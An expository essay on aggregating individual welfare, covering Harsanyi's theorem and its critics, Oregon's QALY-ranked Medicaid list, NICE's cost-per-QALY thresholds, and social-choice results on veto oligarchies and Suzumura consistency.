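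On the scale from worst option to best, adding an option can change how the others rank. Suppose the planner adds a transplant that would do Dev twice as much good as the new drug and do nothing for Emil. This halves Dev's other numbers, so the older medicine's total falls from 1.1 to 0.75 and it now ranks below giving Emil the new drug, even though nobody has changed his mind about either option. The scale from death to the best health a patient can reach has the same problem, because the transplant raises the top of Dev's scale. The scale from death to full health avoids it, but someone still has to decide to use that scale, as Oregon's planners did when they ranked treatments for public funding.

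We can't tell which scale is right by watching the planner. She would give weights of 3 and 4 if she counted both patients equally on the scale from death to full health, but also if she used the scale from worst option to best and thought Emil mattered a third more than Dev.

Another argument of Harsanyi's, from 1953, gives everyone equal consideration. The planner imagines that she has an equal chance of being Dev or Emil, and asks what she would want for herself. She must still compare being Dev after treatment with being Emil after treatment, so the choice of scale depends on how she imagines being each of them.

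The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggests a more direct measurement in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Following the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, he uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit. If Dev's treatment raises his happiness by 30 units and Emil's raises his by 40, Emil gains more. But the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sees no particular reason why the number of units should match how much a change matters. Emil might be better at noticing small differences.

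John Broome thinks that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". Nebel reports that Broome also holds that amounts of people's good get their meaning from the requirement that they add up to the general good. On this view, saying that Emil would gain more than Dev just means that treating Emil would do more good overall. Nebel instead prefers to think that we can compare the two gains independently. If Broome is right, the planner can use a sum to keep her judgments consistent but not to find out whom to treat.

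### Is tossing a coin better?

Suppose that the older medicine has run out and the planner gives the patients equal weight, scoring each patient's utility from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Treating either Dev or Emil scores 1 in total, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so she must be indifferent among all three. Diamond (1967) objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that the coin is better because it gives both patients a chance.

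To agree with Diamond, the planner has to give up part of expected utility theory. If treating Dev and treating Emil are equally good, replacing one with the other inside a coin toss shouldn't change how good the toss is. So a toss between Dev and Emil should be as good as a toss that gives Emil the drug either way. Diamond thought this requirement reasonable for a person's own choices among gambles, but not for a planner's.

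His planner faces a problem once the coin has landed. Suppose Dev wins. She can now give him the drug or toss again. She prefers a toss to giving Dev the drug, so by her own ranking she should toss again, and keep tossing. She will naturally answer that Emil has already had his chance. But that implies that treating Dev after a fair toss is a different outcome from treating him without one.

Broome and others use this distinction to answer Diamond. If it is better for Emil to lose a fair toss than for the planner to pass him over, the outcomes should include that difference. If losing fairly is worth 0.1 to either patient, the toss scores 1.1 and treating one patient without a toss scores 1, so the sum favours the coin. The sum also limits how much the planner will give up for fairness. If the drug were worth only 0.7 to Emil, the toss would score 0.95, and she would give the drug to Dev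 without a toss. Tossing the coin and treating Dev directly are equally good when the drug is worth 0.8 to Emil.

This reply works only if unfairness is bad for Emil himself, since the sum counts only what is good or bad for the patients. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any pattern of choices fits expected utility if we can describe the outcomes as finely as we like. Each new distinction therefore needs a reason. Finally, the proof of the theorem requires the planner to rank every mixture of outcomes, including an impossible gamble in which Emil is certain to lose a fair toss.

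Someone who cares about equality has a separate objection, to the third premise. Suppose the planner can toss a coin to decide which patient gets the only dose, or order two more doses from a supplier who has a 50% chance of delivering, so that either both patients get the drug or neither does. Each patient has a 50% chance of getting the drug under both options, so both are indifferent, and the premise requires the planner to be indifferent too. But anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the supplier, because the patients are then sure to be equally well off. Greaves accepts that people who hold this view have a principled reason to reject the premise. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the planner would be acting on a preference that neither patient has.

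### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorem isn't really about utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up how well people's lives go, but Harsanyi's numbers describe how people choose among gambles. Sen saw no reason to assume that the two are the same.

Suppose Dev and Emil are both very cautious. Because they like a sure thing, the older medicine is worth 0.7 to Dev and 0.4 to Emil in gambles, but it would improve their lives by only 0.5 and 0.3. With equal weights, giving both patients the older medicine is better by 1.1 to 1 if we add up the values from gambles, but giving one patient the new drug is better by 1 to 0.8 if we add up well-being.

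A planner who adds up well-being will sometimes overrule both patients. Suppose she can replace the older medicine with a lottery that gives the new drug to Dev with probability 0.65 and to Emil with probability 0.35. Both would rather have the older medicine, which is worth 0.7 to Dev and 0.4 to Emil. The planner prefers the lottery because one patient is certain to get the new drug. She would be imposing a risk that neither patient wants, even if their caution is a mistake, as Bentham might have said.

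The economist John Weymark developed Sen's objection and added that the sum may be only a matter of notation. Expected utility theory describes how a person ranks gambles, and we choose numbers that make the ranking easy to write down. We could replace all of Dev's and Emil's utilities with their squares and still describe the same ranking of outcomes, but the planner would then be adding the square roots of the new numbers.

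Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, tried to answer both objections. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that she can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. They prove that the utilities that represent people's preferences over gambles must then match their well-being, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

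The main step of the proof relies on two properties of the utilitarian's own utility for an outcome. It depends only on the patients' total well-being and, by Harsanyi's theorem, it is the sum of one part that depends on Dev and another that depends on Emil. A given improvement for Dev therefore adds the same amount to her utility however well off Emil is. But making Emil better off raises the total from which Dev's improvement starts. An extra unit of well-being therefore adds the same amount to her utility whatever the total, so her utility rises in a straight line with total well-being.

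The proof gives Sen little reason to change his mind, because he can deny that a utilitarian's ranking extends to gambles in this way. The planner who overruled the cautious patients is a counterexample, because she ranks outcomes by total well-being and so can't always follow the patients when they agree about a gamble.

Greaves thinks Sen and Weymark have raised a question about words. She compares "well-being" with "big". Suppose someone asks whether a box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we know whether "twice as big" refers to the box's width, the area of a side or its volume. In the same way, people could say which of two lives was better long before they had a precise way to say how much better. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word an exact meaning rather than confusing well-being with something else, and he showed that weighted utilitarianism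 is true when we use the word that way.

She presents this as a tentative conclusion and considers other ways to fix the scale, such as counting noticeable steps or measuring some quantity in the brain. She doubts these would track what matters as well as gambles do, since gambles at least show what people would risk for an improvement. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, had already considered a related defence by Broome and Mathias Risse. He conceded that it identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but didn't think it was enough to save Harsanyi's argument.

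Greaves may be right about what "well-being" means, but the definition doesn't settle what the planner should do for two cautious patients. When they both refuse a gamble, she has to decide whether to follow their preferences or do what she thinks would make their lives go best, and that depends on what she owes them.

### When the patients disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's patients agree on the probabilities in every gamble. Real people often don't, and the sum can then conflict with what everyone wants.

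Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrate this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) with two gentlemen considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both put their own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a planner who sums them prefers no duel whatever she believes about their marksmanship. A planner who follows every unanimous preference has to let them fight.

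The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose a blood test will show which patient the new drug suits, and each patient is 80% sure that the drug suits him. Both would rather have the planner follow the test than give them the older medicine, since following the test is worth 0.8 to each of them, while the older medicine is worth 0.7 to Dev and 0.4 to Emil. If the planner averages their beliefs, she thinks the test is equally likely to favour either of them. With her original weights of 3 and 4, following the test is worth 3.5 and the older medicine is worth 3.7, so she chooses the older medicine even though both patients prefer the test.

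The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this is a general problem. When people's beliefs and utilities both differ, a planner with beliefs and utilities of her own can't respect every unanimous preference unless she in effect lets one person decide. He later called agreement like the duellists' "spurious unanimity", because it depends on two disagreements cancelling out.

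Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening the third premise. Their planner has to share the patients' indifference only when the patients all agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that her utilities are then a weighted sum of the patients' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that her beliefs are a weighted sum of their beliefs. They claim only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden.

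But people can agree on a probability that they would revise if they shared what they know. Suppose each patient knows only his own blood type, A or B, and a procedure works if the two types match and fails otherwise. Each puts the chance of success at 50%. They agree, so the weaker premise applies, but they could find out for certain whether the procedure will work by telling each other their types. *Bayesian social aggregation* makes this kind of objection, and argues that a planner who knows enough about the patients' beliefs to apply the premise already knows enough to pool their private information.

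In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a different rule, under which a unanimous preference counts only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. The preference for the duel does not count, because no belief gives both gentlemen more than a five-in-six chance of winning. Neither does the preference for the blood test, because Dev would need to think it had more than a 70% chance of favouring him, while Emil would need to think that chance was below 60%. The planner could then give both of them the older medicine without dismissing any agreement that a shared belief could justify.

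### Sums without complete rankings

Expected utility theory places strict conditions on preferences, which people may fail to meet even when they agree on the facts. Dev may be unable to rank a longer life with side effects against a shorter one without them, but the theory requires him to be able to compare any two options. He may also refuse to accept even a tiny risk of death for convenience, which violates the condition that any bad outcome is worth risking for a benefit if its probability is low enough.

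McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2020, show that much of Harsanyi's approach survives without these conditions. They begin with a single ranking of the prospects that a person might face, whoever that person is, so comparisons between people are there from the start. They then assume, roughly, that:

- two gambles are equally good if each patient faces the same prospect in both;
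- swapping the patients' places in one branch of a gamble makes no difference;
- if everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the planner ranks gambles as any one of them would.

Now suppose that Dev and Emil are alike in every relevant way. We can think of treating Dev as a coin toss that treats him whether it lands heads or tails. If we swap the patients on tails, each has a 50% chance of treatment, and by the second assumption this gamble is just as good. A coin toss that treats both or neither also gives each patient a 50% chance, so by the first assumption it is just as good too. By the third, the planner ranks it as one person would rank a 50% chance of the drug. So to choose between treating Dev and giving both patients the older medicine, she only has to ask whether a single patient would rather have the older medicine for certain or a 50% chance of the new drug. If the single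 patient can't rank these, neither can she. If he ranks prospects by expected utility, her ranking is the one we get by adding the patients' utilities.

This argument replaces expected utility with assumptions that Diamond and the egalitarian would both reject. The first gives no weight to whether the patients end up equal, and the second implies that a fair toss is no better than simply treating Dev. The planner's decisions may still look egalitarian, because a very cautious person would choose the certain benefit, which here means giving both patients the older medicine.

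In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) allow each person a separate ranking. They keep the requirement that mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change their order, but a ranking can leave some options unranked against each other and treat some goods as infinitely more important than others. In one of their examples, a person finds love and fame only roughly comparable and cares about money only to break ties. Representing her preferences takes a list of numbers instead of a single number. When the group is finite and satisfies the paper's unanimity conditions, a sum of such lists represents its ranking.

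Under one of these conditions, if Dev can't rank two options, the planner can't judge the first to be at least as good as the second, even if Emil and a thousand other patients prefer the first. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies a counterpart of the usual unanimity condition and finds rules for combining incomplete preferences that respect forms of agreement earlier rules missed.

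### What a defender of cycles has to give up

McCarthy and his colleagues drop almost every assumption of expected utility theory but keep transitivity, which is part of their definition of a ranking. Transitivity is the part of Harsanyi's second premise that a defender of cycles has to reject.

The other premises cause no trouble. If every voter is indifferent between two gambles, a majority vote between them is a tie, as the third premise requires. Voters who rank gambles by expected utility will also vote the same way after we mix a third option into both gambles. (With only two patients, majority voting can't produce a cycle at all. It also can't help the planner, because Dev and Emil cancel each other out whenever they disagree.)

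But rejecting transitivity has a price when chance is involved. Suppose that the three friends from the first example, whose majority prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, let a die choose their snack. They can use either of two plans:

| Roll | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Prefer the snack from Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | apples | cherries | Betty, Chico |
| 3 or 4 | bananas | apples | Alan, Chico |
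| 5 or 6 | cherries | bananas | Alan, Betty |

Whatever the roll, a majority will prefer the snack from Plan 2. Yet both plans give each snack a one-in-three chance, so all three friends are indifferent between the plans before the roll. If the group is indifferent too, it has to give up the principle that a gamble is better if its result is better however chance turns out. If the group prefers Plan 2, it has a preference that none of its members share.

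A group of friends may be able to accept this, since none of them has contradicted themselves. It is much harder to accept for a planner who claims to know which outcome is better, because she would have to say that Plan 2 is certain to turn out better and also that it is no better than Plan 1. The friends also have a practical problem. Whatever number comes up, a trader who waits until after the roll can charge them ten cents to switch from Plan 1 to Plan 2, although none of them would have paid anything to switch before the roll.

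## Oregon's ranked list of treatments: a single scale in public use

In 1989, Oregon's legislature voted to extend Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to every legal resident below the federal poverty line. To make this affordable, the state would stop covering some treatments. A Health Services Commission of 11 members would rank treatments, the legislature would set a budget, and Medicaid would cover treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out. If the budget later fell short, the state had to find more money or drop treatments from the bottom of the list. It couldn't remove people from the programme or pay doctors less.

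The commission therefore had to compare one patient's gain with another's, as the planner did with Dev and Emil, but for a whole state. In May 1990 it released a draft that ranked about 1,600 condition-treatment pairs by cost per unit of health gained.

### A year of health as the unit

The unit was a year in good health. A year in poorer health counted as a fraction of a unit, and death counted as 0. Health economists usually call this unit a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. In Oregon people also called it a well-year.

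To find the fractions, researchers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians in early 1990. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains the method. People scored six limitations and 23 symptoms from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), and the commission turned the average scores into deductions from 1. For example, the deduction was 0.370 for permanent stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea, and 0.049 for having to stay in a hospital or nursing home. Someone with both problems would be rated 1 − 0.370 − 0.049 = 0.581. A treatment that restored that person to good health for ten years would gain 0.419 × 10 = 4.19 well-years.

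Oregon doctors estimated what each treatment would achieve, and the state ranked treatments by their cost per well-year gained, lowest first. If the estimates are right, paying for treatments in this order buys the most well-years the budget allows, because moving a dollar to a treatment further down the list would buy fewer. This is a policy of summed utilities, in which a well-year counts the same whoever gets it.

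### Tooth caps and appendectomies

The draft placed surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, at about the same level as dental caps for an exposed or nearly exposed tooth pulp, as Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, recall. The physician David Hadorn published the figures in 1991:

| | Dental cap | Appendectomy |
|---|---|---|
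| Improvement in quality of life | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Years it lasts | 4 | 48 |
| Well-years gained per patient | 0.32 | 46.56 |
| Cost per patient | $38.10 | $5,744 |
| Cost per well-year | $119 | $123 |

An appendectomy does about 146 times as much good as a tooth cap, but it costs 151 times as much, so the cap ranks slightly higher. For the price of one appendectomy, the state could cap the teeth of 150 people, who would gain 48 well-years in total.

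The order of these two treatments would have mattered in practice only if the money had run out between them, and a budget large enough for the caps would almost certainly have paid for appendectomies too. But the law required a list "from the most important to the least important", and hardly anyone thinks capping a tooth is more important than removing an infected appendix. Cost per well-year measures how cheaply a treatment improves health, so a vital treatment can rank low because it is expensive.

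The commission never sent the draft to the legislature. According to CancerNetwork's *Oregon implements plan using prioritized list*, its chairman, an accountant named Gregory, called the list "disastrous" and complained that the computer had made diaper rash a top health concern. He had expected to work quickly from computerized data, but found that most of the cost-effectiveness data didn't exist. Other critics objected to the whole plan. Al Gore, then a senator, called Oregon's decision to ration care for poor women and children "a declaration of unconditional surrender", an objection that would apply to any ranked list.

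### The second list

The Office of Technology Assessment traced what the commission did next. The health consumer advocate Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, later put its evaluation before Oregon's legislature. For the list of May 1991, the commission abandoned cost per well-year and worked in three stages:

1. It sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, drawing on views from public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery, such as appendectomy, came first, followed by maternity care. Treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life came last.
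2. Within each category, it ranked treatments by the average improvement in quality of life, without dividing by cost.
3. It went through the list line by line and moved whatever seemed out of place.

The categories kept large numbers of small benefits from outweighing life-saving treatment, much as the fixed line between serious and minor pains does. The commission counted a condition as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients died of it. This had the usual drawback of a fixed line, that a small change in the death rate could move a treatment past hundreds of others. Commissioners could also reasonably call a recurring illness either acute or chronic, and the choice could greatly change its treatment's rank.

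The third stage changed the list more than the commission realized. Its staff thought they had moved about a quarter of the pairs, but when the Office of Technology Assessment compared the lists before and after the review, it found that 53% had moved by at least 25 lines and 24% by at least 100. Cost affected the ranking again at this stage, since 15 of the 25 most expensive treatments dropped by 100 lines or more. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 lines, which excluded diaper rash, now on line 649.

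### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it because the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's. That premise conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had just come into force.

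Sullivan's department objected to the telephone survey because people without a disability tend to underestimate how good life with one can be. The commission's own report had found that people who had experienced a health problem thought it less severe than others did. Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the final list. But the state's analysis showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161. The department also objected that commissioners had considered patients' "ability to function" when they adjusted the list by hand.

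A better survey would have solved only part of this problem. Suppose two people need the same operation to survive, and each would then live another ten years, one in good health and the other using a wheelchair. Oregon's survey deducted 0.373 per year for having to use a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control, so saving the wheelchair user would count as 6.27 well-years instead of 10. An earlier survey in San Diego had deducted only 0.060 for a similar state, which would raise the figure to 9.4. But any deduction makes saving the wheelchair user's life count for less, and without a deduction, getting somebody out of a wheelchair would not count as a benefit. A planner who wants to count that benefit without counting the wheelchair user's life for less therefore cannot simply add up well-years.

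The federal government approved a revised plan in 1993, and the list took effect in February 1994. The computer now sorted treatments by how well they prevented death and how much they cost. The commission then moved about 75% of the lines by hand, according to its *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*.

Research by Oberlander and colleagues, cited in The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*, found that Oregon's ranking of treatments excluded very few services, and that the state covered more than before and saved only about 2%. The list may not last much longer. The Health Evidence Review Commission (2022), which now maintains it, reports that related federal authority expires on 1 January 2027. Oregon Health Authority's *BUP Workgroup Recommendations* set out how the state could move away from the list while keeping its main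 functions.

### Bad data or a bad principle?

Hadorn thought that the 1990 list would have failed even with good data because it neglected the rule of rescue, the conviction that we must save an identifiable person whose life is in danger even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Another physician, David Eddy, put more of the blame on how Oregon carried out the analysis. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to Eddy's 1991 review, lists the faults he found: errors in the costs, imprecise descriptions of states of health, a misapplied method, and the omission of values such as the rule of rescue. Eddy did not conclude from these faults that cost-effectiveness itself was to blame.

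The survey gives Eddy plenty of support. Here are some of its deductions beside those from San Diego, where Robert Kaplan and his colleagues had asked similar questions in the 1970s:

| Problem | Oregon | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 | 0.101 |
| Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 | 0.407 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 | 0.290 |
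| In bed, or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else | 0.560 | 0.077 |

By Oregon's figures, permanent blackouts are only twice as bad as wearing glasses, and less than a third as bad as an upset stomach. This is probably because the commission calculated the score for blackouts indirectly. People scored most symptoms individually, but they scored blackouts only as part of a package with several other problems. The commission then subtracted the score for a smaller package.

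In addition, 38% of the respondents gave at least some answers that contradicted each other, and eight people scored the best possible state of health below the worst. Many may also have ignored the instructions about duration. Oregonians had to imagine each problem as permanent, while people in San Diego had to imagine a single day of it, yet more than half of the comparable deductions differed by no more than 20%. This is a serious flaw because the formula multiplies the deduction by the number of years.

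Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the finished lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings agreed perfectly, and one near 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commission had built without the formula. Published studies existed for only some of the treatments, but on this evidence the 1990 list didn't rank them by cost-effectiveness, so its failure tells us little about what would happen to a list that did.

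Tooth caps may also have ranked too high because people seem to exaggerate minor problems when they rate health on a numerical scale. In a study that Baron and Ubel describe, people imagined a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurt mildly about once a month, and on average they scored life with it at 92 out of 100. Taken literally, that score means that curing 13 people of such cysts would do more good than saving one person's life, if both benefits lasted equally long. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cyst's deduction is 0.08, the same size as the benefit assigned to a tooth cap. If the cap's true benefit were 0.04, its cost per well-year would double to $238 and it would rank well below appendectomy.

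But correcting the figure would not answer Hadorn's objection. It would raise the number of caps that equal one appendectomy from 146 to 291, and someone who thinks that no number of caps should outweigh a life will reject both figures.

Baron and Ubel also tested whether people would object to a ranked list when bad data could not be the reason. They asked 70 people to rate 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showed each person a list based on that person's own ratings. Of the 70, 47 wanted to change the order, and they tended to move up treatments that were expensive or did a lot of good. The tendency was weak, with average correlations of about 0.1. Their explanation is that people looking at a finished list focus on the benefit to each patient and partly forget the cost, even though it is printed beside each treatment. If that is right, some of the discomfort with Oregon's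 list came from this error rather than from a moral objection to the sum.

Some researchers think the scores can be adjusted to include the rule of rescue. Suppose someone scores a condition halfway between death and good health, but would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. The score values a cure at half a life, but the choice implies that it is worth at most a quarter. If a planner uses a quarter instead, life-saving treatments will move up the list.

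Oregon eventually did something similar with its categories. Its later formula scores each treatment on criteria such as its effect on healthy life and on suffering, adds up the scores, and multiplies the total by effectiveness, by need and by a weight for the category. According to the State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology*, fewer than 5% of lines needed moving by hand, compared with over 70% under the previous method. The commission chose weights that gave acceptable results, so the drop isn't independent evidence that the new ranking is right. But it does show that commissioners could accept a formula that adds up scores, provided they set the weights themselves.

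Eddy was mostly right about why the 1990 list looked so strange, but Hadorn was right that better data alone would not have fixed it. In practice, the commission sided with Hadorn by putting life-saving treatment in the top category instead of waiting for better figures.

### England's threshold and its exceptions

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service in England should pay for. It also uses QALYs, but it compares each medicine's cost per QALY with a threshold instead of publishing a ranking of all treatments, so the public doesn't see a dental treatment listed above an appendectomy.

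For years NICE's threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), NICE normally accepted medicines below the range and rejected those above it. For medicines inside the range, the committee considered other factors, such as uncertainty. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE applies it to both new and ongoing appraisals.

NICE makes several exceptions. Under rules it introduced in 2022, health gains count for more when patients are severely ill. NICE estimates how many QALYs patients will lose to their condition under existing treatment, compared with other people of the same age and sex. If they lose at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85% of what they would otherwise have had, each QALY they gain counts as 1.2. If they lose at least 18, or at least 95%, it counts as 1.7.

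A medicine that costs £50,000 per QALY is treated as costing about £29,400 with the top weight, which is within the range, and about £41,700 with the lower weight, which is above it. Patients who lose 17.9 QALYs could therefore miss out on a medicine that patients who lose 18 would get, unless they qualify by percentage.

These weights don't produce cycles, because each weight depends on how ill the patients are, not on which other treatment we compare theirs with. Every medicine still has a single figure. But they satisfy the rule of rescue only in part, because enough small benefits can still outweigh a large one. If we gave Oregon's appendectomy the top weight, it would take 248 dental caps to outweigh it instead of 146.

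Someone also has to set the numbers. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the recent rise in the thresholds was the first formal one since NICE began in 1999. NICE said it could not raise them until the Secretary of State for Health directed it to, and that elected governments should decide overall spending in a tax-funded health service. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. Patients who need them will benefit, but if the budget doesn't grow to match, other patients will lose care that may have produced more health for the same money.

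A common scale with stated exceptions lets anyone work out what an exception costs. For very rare diseases, NICE allows £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. At the top of that range, one QALY for a patient with a very rare disease costs as much as eight or nine for other patients at £35,000 each. People may disagree about whether that is too much, but they know the figure in dispute. That argument was much harder to have in Oregon in 1991, when the commission moved a quarter of the items on its list by 100 lines or more and thought it had made only minor changes.

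## A council in which every member has a veto: rankings with ties and gaps

Oregon's planners and NICE had to decide how much one patient's gain counts against another's. A group can avoid such comparisons by ranking one option above another only when every member agrees, which gives each member a veto.

Suppose a town council has two members, Farah and Gus, and the town owns a field by the river. The council is considering three options:

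- A is to keep the river field.
- B is to have a field by the school instead.
- A-minus is to have the river field but $10,000 less in the bank.

Both members prefer A to A-minus. But Farah thinks the school field is much better than the river field, Gus thinks the reverse, and $10,000 isn't enough to change either's mind:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | B | A | A-minus |
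| Gus | A | A-minus | B |

In 1970 Amartya Sen examined a rule that suits this council, in which X is at least as good as Y unless everyone prefers Y. (In Sen's full version, Y also wins if some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent.) Under this rule, the council strictly prefers A to A-minus and ranks B as tied with both.

Under this rule, the council's strict preferences are always transitive, because if everyone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then everyone prefers X to Z. Its ties are not transitive. A-minus ties with B and B ties with A, but the council prefers A to A-minus. Alan and Betty's snacks produced the same pattern, which no weak order allows.

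### Why the vetoes are hard to avoid

Sen's rule never cycles, has no dictator and meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement of a weak order. In the winter of 1968–69 the philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out which rules remain if we require transitivity only of a group's strict preferences, not of its ties. His paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, was published decades later (Gibbard 2014). It concludes that we are left with "a vastly unsatisfactory system, a liberum veto oligarchy". The liberum veto let any single deputy block the old Polish parliament.

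An oligarchy, in this sense, is a set of people with two powers. If they all prefer X to Y, so does the whole group. If even one of them prefers X to Y, the group can't prefer Y to X. A dictator is an oligarchy of one, and in our council both members are oligarchs.

To see why there must be an oligarchy, suppose Farah can overrule Gus about the fields, so that the council ranks B above A when she prefers B and he prefers A. Now add another field, W. Farah ranks B first, A second and W third. Gus ranks A above both of the others. Then:

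1. The council still ranks B above A, because Arrow's independence condition makes W irrelevant to that pair.
2. It ranks A above W, because both members do.
3. It therefore ranks B above W, because its strict preferences are transitive.

We never said how Gus ranks B against W, so his opinion about them makes no difference, and Farah decides that pair alone. We can repeat the argument with other options to show that she decides every pair, which makes her a dictator. So if the council has no dictator, neither member can ever overrule the other. *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984) gives a short proof for groups of any size, applying similar reasoning to the smallest set of people who always get whatever they all want.

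If the rule has to treat everyone alike, everyone is an oligarch, and all five candidates in Ward 2 would have tied as long as each had one supporter who ranked them first. In another early paper, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), Gibbard answers the philosopher Frederic Schick, who had hoped to escape Arrow's theorem by allowing intransitive ties. Gibbard thought the oligarchy result was as embarrassing as Arrow's.

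Gibbard blamed a different assumption, that a single ranking determines what the group chooses from any set of available options. He thought Arrow's argument for independence undermines this assumption. If officials should ignore a dead candidate because only the available options matter, it isn't obvious why the group's choice between two options should constrain its choice among three.

### Forbidding only cycles

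A group could ask for even less and forbid only cycles of strict preference, but this still tends to give somebody a veto. If we replace the respects in Rabinowicz's cycle of 100 options with voters, every step in the cycle has a majority of 99 to 1. To avoid the cycle, the group must decline to follow at least one of these majorities, which lets one person block the other 99.

In 1972 the economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a general version, which Tanaka (2005) presents as the "vetoer theorem". It adds the requirement that a tie must break as soon as one member changes their mind in favour of an option. In all but the smallest groups, someone then has a veto over every pair of options. Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that without this requirement, when there are more options than people, somebody can still veto a certain number of pairs, and that person's share approaches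 all of them as the number of options grows. Schwartz notes that adding a little to Arrow's assumptions produces a cycle.

In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a condition weaker than transitivity but stronger than a ban on cycles of strict preference. The condition, called Suzumura consistency, forbids any chain of "at least as good as" that returns to its start and contains at least one strict preference. Under Sen's rule the council violates it, because A-minus is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A, and A is strictly better than A-minus.

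Bossert and Suzumura (2007) explain in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* that this condition holds exactly when some weak order agrees with all of the ranking's strict preferences and ties. The group could then fill in the missing comparisons without changing any it has already made. The council can't do this, because any weak order that ties B with both A and A-minus must also tie A with A-minus. But if the council leaves B unranked against them, there is no longer a chain, and Farah's and Gus's rankings both complete the council's.

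Suzumura consistency also lets a group go beyond unanimity if it has more people than options. Bossert and Suzumura show that with three options, a majority can prevail if fewer than a third of those who take sides oppose it. With four options, fewer than a quarter must oppose it, and so on. Suppose nobody is indifferent and fewer than a third oppose each step of a three-option cycle. Then at least one person supports every step, so that person's own preferences form a cycle, which we have ruled out.

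With four people and three options, for instance, a vote of three to one can rank one option above another. X may then beat Y and Y beat Z while the group splits evenly between X and Z, leaving them unranked, so the ranking is consistent but not transitive. The conditions even permit a group of seven to act on a vote of five to two but not on one of six to one, though it is hard to imagine anyone wanting such a rule. These rules would have helped little in Ward 2, because with five candidates a winning side would have needed more than four fifths of the vote, and all three contests between the leading candidates were close.

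### A tie or a gap?

If the council chooses only once, it doesn't matter whether we call A and B tied or unranked. Weymark shows that when no member is indifferent between any options, both descriptions leave the same options unbeaten, which here are A and B but not A-minus. Weymark also proves that a group that insists on full transitivity but allows gaps still gets an oligarchy, except that disagreement among the oligarchs produces a gap instead of a tie.

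The usual argument for gaps is the small-improvement argument, which we used earlier to tell a gap from a tie with a hundred-dollar raise. The philosopher Joseph Raz made it with the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. We can test the council by making A slightly worse instead. If A and B were tied, B would beat this worse version, A-minus. Gus vetoes that ranking, so A and B are not tied.

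Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) point out in *Small amendment arguments* that this reasoning assumes that a strict preference carries over from one tied option to the other. Anyone who accepts intransitive ties, which Sen's rule allows, can rank every pair and reject the argument. If the ranking is Suzumura consistent, however, there must be a gap somewhere among the three options, though not necessarily between the original two. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that such cases may threaten rational choice only if the ranking has no gaps.

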